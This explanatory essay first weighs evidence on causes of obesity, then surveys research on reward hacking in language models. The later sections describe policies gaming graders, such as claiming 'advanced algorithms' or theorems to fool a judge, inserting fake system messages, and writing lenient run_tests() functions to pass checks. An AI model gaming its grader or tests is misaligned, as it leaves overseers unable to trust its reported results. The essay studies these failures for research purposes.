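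David Allison, one of the researchers, argued that more food and less exercise could not explain the laboratory animals' weight gain. He mainly suspected pollutants and viruses, according to The Scientist's *Animals are getting fatter, too*. In Katsnelson's article, the nutrition researcher Jaap Seidell replied that there was too little information to rule out changes in diet or living conditions. For instance, laboratories may have changed the number of rodents per cage, which would affect how much the animals exercise. Seidell also suspected the researchers of trying to draw attention away from food and inactivity. Allison had received money from food companies, although he said that no company had financed this study.

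The animals may also have changed. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span* suggests that breeders have inadvertently selected laboratory rodents for higher food intake. As evidence, it cites wild mice that ate less than several laboratory strains even after four generations in captivity with unlimited food. If that selection continued during the years Klimentidis and colleagues studied, laboratory rodents could have become heavier even if their environment stayed the same.

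*On not getting contaminated by the wrong obesity ideas*, a post by the LessWrong commenter Natália, reports an attempt to replicate the result with the most common laboratory mouse strain. After adjustment for age, the mice had become slightly but not significantly lighter, and five other common strains gave similar results. The post presents this as a conflict with the earlier findings, but its data began in 2000, while the toxicology programme's mice covered 1982 to 2003. Laboratory mice could have gained weight in the 1980s and 1990s and then stopped.

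The post criticized *A Chemical Hunger*, a series of blog posts by Slime Mold Time Mold that attributes the obesity epidemic to environmental contaminants and cited weight gain in "wild" animals. In *Lithium Yay* (2025), Slime Mold Time Mold explained that "wild" had meant feral rats and conceded that there are few data on truly wild animals.

If a contaminant did make animals fat, their environment would have changed, but this would not necessarily be a proxy failure, because a chemical could make the body store more fat from the same meal whether or not the animal followed a misleading signal. The animal evidence therefore leaves open whether something besides food contributed to obesity, but it doesn't favour any of the three mechanisms.

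### Brands owned by tobacco companies

Between the 1980s and the early 2000s, cigarette makers owned some of the largest American food companies. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. Researchers could therefore compare food companies whose owners had long sold an addictive product with those that had other owners.

In 2023, Tera Fazzino and colleagues identified tobacco-owned brands from company documents. They used US Department of Agriculture data to classify 105 foods from those brands and 587 from others, all sold between 1988 and 2001, and counted how many in each group were hyperpalatable. One qualifying combination of nutrients was more than 25% of calories from fat and at least 0.3% sodium (Chef Dr. Mike, *US Tobacco Companies & Hyper-Palatable Foods*).

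Foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29% more likely than competitors' foods to be high in both fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to be high in both carbohydrate and sodium. Both differences were statistically significant. KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food* says these combinations make food hard to stop eating.

The comparison does not show that the tobacco companies made the foods this way. A company that bought a maker of processed cheese or salted crackers would own many fatty or salty foods before it changed a single recipe. To separate the effect of ownership from the choice of what to buy, researchers would need to know how both groups of brands changed after the purchases:

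$$(\text{tobacco}_{\text{after}} - \text{tobacco}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

In an invented example, the hyperpalatable share rises from 50% to 65% in the tobacco-owned brands and from 40% to 50% in the others. The final gap is 15 points, but only 5 of them appeared under tobacco ownership. Even those 5 points reflect ownership only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

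By 2018, the difference had largely disappeared. More than 57% of foods were high in fat and sodium, and more than 17% were high in carbohydrate and sodium, regardless of whether a tobacco company had once owned the brand. Other companies may have copied successful recipes, or the whole industry may already have been moving in the same direction.

*Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* compared foods from 17 countries and found that American foods were more likely to be hyperpalatable than foods from most of the others, while Italian and German foods were much less likely to be hyperpalatable. Fazzino, Summo and Pasqualone (2024), in *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods*, point out that Italy has largely kept its local food production, while multinational companies may saturate other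 countries with hyperpalatable foods. But Italy also has a different cuisine, and its shoppers may choose different foods.

*Are ultra-processed foods too tasty* also disputes what the classification measures. It argues that the concept is circular, because hyperpalatable foods are defined by nutrient combinations already linked to overeating, and their palatability is then used to explain the overeating. The article cites a review that concluded that palatability affects what people eat but not how much. The objection weakens the inference from recipe to overeating, but not the finding that the recipes differed. The feeding trials leave the role of palatability uncertain too.

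Tobacco companies may have made the rise in American obesity worse, but they can't have started it, because it was well under way before they bought the large food companies. About 13.4% of American adults were already obese in 1960–1962, up from perhaps 1.5% to 3% around 1900. Slime Mold Time Mold and Natália both accept these figures, though they disagree about whether to call the later acceleration abrupt.

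### What the company documents add

Internal documents can reveal a company's intentions, which cannot be inferred from the composition of its food. In June 2026, the *American Journal of Public Health* published a set of papers that drew partly on tobacco-company archives. NPR's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* reports that Laura Schmidt of the University of California, San Francisco, traced how Philip Morris developed Lunchables, a line of packaged lunches. The company had used flavour technology to make low-nicotine cigarettes more pleasant, and it applied the same technology to low-fat cheese and processed meat.

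This is evidence of deliberate design for appeal. However, a company could want to make low-fat cheese taste better without having measured whether doing so makes people eat more than they need. The Consumer Brands Association, which represents food and drink manufacturers, told NPR that its members offer safe, affordable products and the information people need to choose among them, but its response did not address whether the companies studied overeating.

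Fazzino told NPR that tobacco companies, which had sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who worried about their health, also developed "light" and reduced foods. Their express goal was to keep customers who might otherwise have stopped buying products such as cheese. The customers' worry was a defence, and the companies responded to it with new products, as an exploiter making a counter-adaptation would. Whether this harmed anyone depends on what customers would otherwise have eaten. Someone who would have given up cheese may have gone on eating it, while someone who would have bought the full-fat version may have eaten less fat.

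### How companies respond to taxes and labels

A tax or warning label changes what a company gains from a recipe, so the company's response is a test of how it adapts. The response defeats the rule if it restores the old consumption, but meets the rule's purpose if it keeps sales up while reducing the harm, even when the company acted only to protect its profits. A change of recipe could produce either result, so telling them apart requires data on what people consumed.

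The United Kingdom announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p a litre on those with 5 to 8 g, and 24p a litre above that. Many changed their recipes before the levy began. The maker of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar from 10.3 g to 4.7 g per 100 ml and replaced the missing sugar with sweeteners. It later brought back an older, sugary recipe as a separate product.

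A recipe with 4.7 g of sugar was plainly aimed at the threshold, but it also removed more than half of the sugar, as the government had wanted. David Pell and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2021 that, a year after the levy began, British households were buying about as much soft drink as they would have without it, but with about 30 g less sugar a week.

The effect was small, though. Thirty grams of sugar a week is about 120 kcal, or 17 kcal a day for a household and about 7 for each person. People could easily have replaced that with other food.

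Chile introduced black warning labels in 2016 for foods and drinks high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, along with limits on marketing to children and on sales in schools. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2020) compared drink purchases after the law with the trend before it. Calories from drinks that qualified for a warning fell by about 12 kcal per person per day. Calories from other drinks rose by about 6, and total calories from drinks fell by about 7. (The three figures come from separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly.)

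This is partial replacement, because products without a warning replaced some of the lost calories but most of the reduction remained. Shoppers may have switched drinks, companies may have reformulated them to avoid the label, or both. Because the law's parts took effect together, the purchase data can't isolate the effect of the labels.

Neither case looks like the arms races between bacteria and phages, in which one side's improvement cancels the other's. But each covers only drinks, and only the first year or two after a single rule. A company that sells less sugar in drinks might sell more in biscuits. To find out, researchers would have to track households' total purchases for years and check whether the calories rise again.

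### Appetite drugs

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Of all these measures, they come closest to weakening selection in the tomato example, because the food on sale stays the same but the people choosing it respond to it less. In a large trial published in 2021, people taking semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks.

A drug that suppresses appetite should cause weight loss whether people overeat because food is plentiful, because it is unusually rich or because a company designed it to make them overeat. The weight loss therefore does not identify the mechanism behind obesity.

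Food companies' responses could be more informative. In 2024, Nestlé announced Vital Pursuit, a line of small, high-protein frozen meals for people taking GLP-1 drugs. In 2025, Conagra, another large food company, began labelling some of its existing frozen meals "GLP-1 friendly". These products protect sales to customers who eat less, much as "light" foods did, but their small portions don't get those customers to eat as much as before.

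A harmful counter-adaptation would be food that made people on the drugs eat as much as they did before taking them. Researchers could test for this with a form of time-shift experiment. They would serve both users and non-users a company's recipes from before and after the drugs became common. If the newer recipes raised intake mainly among users, the company would have adapted to the drugs' effect. If they raised intake equally in both groups, the change would probably have some other cause. The launch of a new product line isn't enough to show this adaptation, because it indicates what a company hopes to sell, not how much people eat.

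### Competition without intent

Companies may cause overeating without wanting to, like the bakery with its soft bread. Suppose, for illustration, that the softer recipe starts with 1% of the market and its sales grow 20% a year relative to the firmer one. The soft bread would overtake the firm bread in about 25 years. Competition could therefore explain why the foods of all companies looked alike by 2018, without a plan to cause overeating.

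*Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* describes how companies expanded the markets for sugar, cigarettes and prescription opioids through new products, mass production and advertising. *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* argues that tobacco and food companies show how corporations can optimize products for repeated use while stressing personal responsibility. One of its authors has advised law firms on cases about ultra-processed food, and a group that campaigns on food policy funded the work. These ties are a reason to check the claim against company records. The claim could be true even if the companies did not intend harm.

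The reply about competition is a good answer to the charge that companies set out to make people ill, but a weaker answer to the charge of exploitation, because exploitation doesn't require intent. A cuckoo lineage counts as an exploiter without intending anything, and a company can adapt in the same way by dropping products that sell badly.

The British levy showed that companies change their recipes when the payoff changes, which meets one of the conditions for exploitation. But it also matters whether their profit comes from overeating. Overeating could still be a side effect if soft bread sells well because it is cheaper, keeps longer or suits children.

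One way to test whether profit from overeating has shaped recipes would be to compare food made for sellers who gain when people eat more with food made for sellers who lose. A shop earns more when people finish a packet quickly and buy another, while a caterer who charges a fixed fee per person loses money when diners eat more. If the same manufacturer sold softer, denser food to shops than to such caterers, and price, storage and the diners' tastes did not explain the difference, that would be evidence that profit from overeating had shaped the recipes.

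### Why obesity has no single cause

Environmental shift has the strongest support of the three explanations. Body fat rises with economic development, people overeat at energy densities well within the natural range, and baboons with plentiful food become fat even when nobody is exploiting them. The main reservation is that "environment" includes many possible causes, and the population data rule out only lower energy expenditure as the main one.

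The evidence for extreme optimization is weaker. The claim that people are responding to a supernormal stimulus is plausible but remains unproven without a feeding trial that pushes combinations of food properties, such as softness and density, to extreme values.

There is good evidence that some companies designed food for appeal and adapted when customers or governments pushed back. The case for adversarial exploitation still lacks evidence that they gained from overeating itself and changed their products accordingly. Internal records of what companies measured would help more than another comparison of recipes.

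McGrosky and colleagues put the share due to lower energy expenditure at about a tenth, but the other nine-tenths cannot be divided between plentiful food, extreme food and exploitation, because these causes depend on each other. A snack that a company has refined for decades adds little to the weight of people who can rarely afford it, and cheap, plentiful food may add less weight where most of it is plain. Taking away either the refined recipe or the plenty could prevent much of the same weight gain, so the shares would add up to more than 100%, as with the dyed tomatoes and the strict search.

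## Reward hacking: how true quality changes as optimization increases

Machine-learning researchers can repeat a training run and stop it at any point, so they can plot true quality against optimization pressure and see whether the proxy kept tracking the goal as selection became stronger. Nobody can do the same for food by rerunning its history with weaker selection for taste. The plot is also more informative than the ethologists' response curve because it shows true quality itself.

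### How far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output, one works out how many times more probable the new policy makes it than the original policy did, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the new policy produces. If $P$ is the new policy and $Q$ the original,

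$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a policy answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If the trained policy says "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence can be much larger for longer answers, because the trained policy might often produce text that the original almost never did.

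The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, but the answers that users see do. Their KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

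Reinforcement learning changes the model. Each update builds on the previous one, so the policy can move much further, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Reaching a given grader score therefore takes more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the two methods.

### The first overoptimization curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this way of studying reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. "True quality" in these curves therefore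 means the gold model's score.

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas described the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is 0 for the original policy. A larger $\alpha$ makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start to fall sooner.

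The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and quality is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (approximate) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
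| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sampling 22,000 answers gives no better result here than sampling six. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls more gradually. Its formula can't be right very close to the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas for their fit to the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

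Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy earned a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

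### Which mechanism bends the curve

Gao and colleagues relate their formulas to Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. Even before the curve bends, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, which they attribute to regressional error. They expect extremal failure to account for most of $\beta$. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. In causal failure, the proxy might reward length because informative answers tend to be long, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. This would look much like regressional error.

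This interpretation of the formulas is reasonable, but it isn't a test, because $\beta$ reflects anything that bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy, and they assumed their own models were not capable of this.

Best-of-n sampling provides a better argument against exploitation in these experiments. Quality rose and then fell even though the policy was frozen and couldn't adapt to the grader, as an exploiter must. In reinforcement learning the policy does adapt, but the two methods gave similar curves when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose less at first for the same proxy score, then reached a higher peak. If the policy's adaptation had been a major extra source of harm, reinforcement learning should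 have had the lower peak.

### When noise alone produces a fall

The case for extremal failure also depends on what kind of errors the grader makes. With normally distributed noise, the expected goal value always rises with the proxy value, so noise alone can't explain a fall. This does not hold for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. (Formally, the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.)

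Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty. Suppose a policy behaves as it did before training, except that one answer in every $t$ is now one that the grader overrates by at least $t$ points. This raises the average reward by about 1 point or more. The KL divergence is the same kind of two-part sum as for the yes-or-no question:

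$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $p = 1/t$ is how often the new policy gives such answers, and $q$ is how often the original policy did. The table shows the divergence for two invented error distributions.

| $t$ | Heavy-tailed errors ($q = 1/t^3$) | Light-tailed errors ($q = e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can earn the extra point, or any amount of extra reward, with almost no penalty by very rarely giving wildly overrated answers. Almost all its answers are the same as before and the overrated ones are no better, so true quality stays the same. With light-tailed errors, earning the extra point always incurs some penalty. If those errors are also independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps raising true quality.

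Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model, which suggests light tails. A search for text with unusually high scores found only very improbable strings. A policy that used the best one for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rare, extreme errors.

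If errors are light-tailed, something else must have caused quality to fall in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality, so the answers the proxy overrated most also got low scores from the gold model.

Best-of-n can bring average quality below that of a randomly chosen answer only if the grader's errors depend on quality. If they don't, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of getting the top score as a worse one, however many answers best-of-n samples. Heavy-tailed errors can then make average quality drift back to its starting level, but not below it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly finds that when rewards are bounded and errors are independent, true quality keeps improving, levels off or returns to its original average, depending on the tail of the errors.

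A fall in true quality from its peak is therefore weaker evidence of extreme optimization than it seems. Investigators should check whether quality drops below its starting level, which independent noise can't cause in best-of-n sampling.

When reward scores are heavy-tailed, researchers need to know which answers get the extreme scores to predict whether true quality will fall. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that heavy tails make best-of-n more likely to pick answers that the grader has badly misjudged. However, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed rewards if correct answers dominate the tail.

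### The same shape in other settings

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on pairs of answers instead of using a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. One might expect this to prevent overoptimization, since there is no separate reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven strengths of KL constraint, and measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, it often peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data.

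Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an under-constrained training problem. Many policies can fit the same comparisons, and some give high probability to poor answers that never appeared in the data. Answer length was part of the problem, especially for the smaller models, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline. True quality can therefore rise and then fall even when no grader scores the policy's new outputs during training.

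The exact formula is less certain than the shape. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these results well, so the data don't show which is right.

In a more recent example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language-model judges and used a larger gold judge to rate the stories. The ratings were Elo scores, which are based on wins and losses, as in chess. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before each verdict, reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an untrained version of the same judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at step 460.

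The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Agreement between proxy and goal before training therefore does little to predict how well the proxy will hold up under optimization. However, the gold judge is a model trained on Reddit votes, so the fall from 803 to 501 might partly reflect its errors on unfamiliar stories. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

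Tasks with checkable answers avoid this weakness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose and then fell as best-of-n sampled more answers. True quality here is whether the answer is correct, so an unreliable gold model can't have caused the fall.

### When true quality stays flat

True quality does not rise and then fall in every run. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimization increases: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. True quality may also barely change while the proxy score climbs, as in the legal-reasoning run that Subramanyam Sahoo and Justin Shenk describe in *Better Call Reward*.

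The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They instructed the model to end with a line stating "yes" or "no". The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The researchers also recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, but didn't use it in training.

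| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Responses with a final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, counting missing answers as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell by more than 40 points, but the average true reward implied by these results fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because a model that stops answering gives fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. Whether quality appears to fall slightly or sharply in this run therefore depends on how one scores a missing answer.

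The answers may also be missing because the responses were cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, and by the end of training, responses filled all 256 tokens. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid committing itself to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk point out that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish between these explanations. They also trained the model only once, so another run might have turned out differently.

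Sahoo and Shenk compare the run to the OpenAI curves, but the run lacks their initial rise. Accuracy fell from 50% to 44% to 33% across the three early points where they measured it. The approximate KL divergence was still below 0.01 at the third point, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Even before training, a score built from the same three features was, if anything, slightly lower for correct answers. The proxy had probably never tracked correctness, so optimization didn't break an existing link between them.

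If true quality rises and then falls, the proxy helped at first and then stopped helping. A flat line fits a proxy that never worked, but it also fits heavy-tailed errors under a tight KL penalty.

True quality can also level off after an initial rise because the grader has run out of information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain:

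$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the grader's training data, $\sigma$ measures how much answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first, moving further from the original policy raises the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, only more data can raise the limit.

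Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$). The fits describe only the height of the peak, so they don't show whether quality levelled off or fell beyond it.

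### Why a shift in the outputs does not reveal its cause

As optimization increases, the grader receives outputs that look less and less like the ones it learned from, but comparing the old and new outputs cannot show why they changed. If the grader rewards length, the policy writes longer answers until they fall outside the range the grader learned from. The grader would also receive longer answers if users began asking questions that need them, even with no increase in optimization.

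Knowing whether the prompts changed helps to separate these cases. In the OpenAI experiments, the researchers chose the prompts and users could not change them, so the drift came from optimization. In a commercial training run, the mix of prompts may change at the same time as the policy. An investigator could then test the original policy on the new prompts. If the grader misjudges those answers, the change in prompts is enough to cause errors. The investigator could also test the trained policy on the old prompts, where misjudged answers would show that optimization is enough to cause them.

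Best-of-n sampling allows an even simpler check, because the rejected answers are still available to compare with the selected ones. If the rejected answers have changed too, and the model has stayed the same, the prompts must have changed.

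## Reward hacking: experiments that vary the model, the grader or the task

A fall in true quality shows that a proxy has failed, but it doesn't show how. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, calls Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" for such failures, because assigning a failure to a category requires evidence of that category's mechanism. Researchers can look for that evidence by changing the policy, the grader or the task and seeing how the hacking changes.

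Most graders have several flaws, and the one a policy exploits first can help show whether it knows about the grader. A policy that knows nothing about the grader can only repeat whatever happened to earn a reward, so it should start with a flaw that it already triggers by accident. An informed adversary could instead pick out the grader's weakest point.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with whole-number answers. The grader was a language model, or judge, that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no maths, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers submitted an example of each of 14 known patterns of this kind to every judge on 471 problems to measure the judge's false-acceptance rate, the share of problems on which it marked the pattern as correct. They also sampled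 the policy before training to see how often it produced each pattern.

They call the combination of the two rates *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in each training step (256 in these experiments), $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern, and $a$ is the false-acceptance rate. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards a pattern earns per step when training begins.

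In one run, 2.13% of the policy's responses merely asserted that its "advanced algorithms" had found the correct answer, and the judge accepted 61% of such claims. Another 0.59% claimed that certain theorems proved the answer correct, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposures were

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

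The judge was weaker against the claim about theorems, but the policy first exploited the claim about algorithms, which earned more than twice as many rewards.

### Separating the policy's habits from the judge's flaws

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the training examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The judges stayed the same, so only the policy's tendency to produce each pattern changed between versions.

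The experiment had 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine tested three other judges on the hard problems, and three used a policy with no added patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

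Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in none of the runs without added patterns. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest production rate in only 2, and in 5 it ranked first on neither rate.

One would expect this from a policy that repeats what has worked, but not from an adversary that knows the judge's weakest point. It doesn't rule out an exploiter like the cuckoo, though. A cuckoo lineage can adapt only through variants that mutation has already produced, so it too might start with a common, moderately successful trick. The order in which a policy uses the judge's flaws can therefore distinguish informed choice from trial and error, but not exploitation from extreme optimization.

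### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues then recorded their predictions for ten more runs before carrying them out. Six of the runs used only two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows two of these runs.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
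|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim about "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| A | Claim about theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Claim about theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern won in all six runs. In run A, the more common pattern won although the judge accepted it less often, while in run B the less common pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often as the other.

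It also gave a rough idea of timing. In the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was approximately

$$t \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the wait. For run A the formula gives step 82, and exploitation began at step 60. All six runs were earlier than predicted but within the 90% range that the researchers had recorded.

The other four runs repeated main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern from the start. In two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern won as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the earlier winner, and another pattern took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicted three of the four winners, and the false-acceptance rate predicted none.

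In the one failure, exposure pointed to the fake system message, but the policy did not learn to use it. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary outputs 26% of the time, so the fake message was hardly more successful than an honest attempt.

### How a policy can end up at the weakest point

The training algorithm in these experiments, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt. A pattern becomes more common if it earns more than the average of its group. At first that average is low, so several patterns can spread, and the one that earns rewards fastest becomes more common than the others. Once it fills most of each group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. After that, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the dominant one.

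Six runs had a second exploited pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern had started ahead, the more accepted one overtook it 10, 20 or 130 steps later. In run A it never did, because the policy had stopped producing the claim about theorems, so training could not reward it.

A policy can reach the judge's weakest point without any information about where it is. An investigator who looked only at the final policy might mistake this for an informed attack, so it is important to record which patterns came first.

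### Hard and easy problems

The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of them the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one.

The judges were not more gullible on hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the responses that showed a pattern on both sets. The difference lay in how much each reward changed the policy. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share $q$, GRPO gives each accepted response a weight, called its advantage, of

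$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The experiment used one small policy, which first had to be taught patterns that other researchers had already catalogued. A larger model might find flaws outside that catalogue or learn what the judge accepts.

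### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when at least half of a policy's responses would be hacks. Their main experiments used programming problems. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so the policy could write a lenient version of its own and pass that.

Samples taken before training were not enough to predict the takeover. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The same starting policy also reached it at different times when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem.

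The researchers therefore combined samples from the untrained policy with data from earlier training runs. For each problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities for every problem, using rules fitted to the earlier runs. These rules capture how a successful hack on one problem makes hacks on other problems more likely.

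SimHack used rules fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the typical step at which hacking took over in eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of each setup were used to predict five others. For one setup, both errors were zero, probably because hacking never took over and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that setup, SimHack's average error would be about 12.9%.

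This can be reconciled with the success of exposure, which also relies on samples taken before training. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of responses per problem constant, so the starting rates had more influence on the outcome. They also looked for a rise of five percentage points, which happens much earlier in training than hacks becoming the majority of responses.

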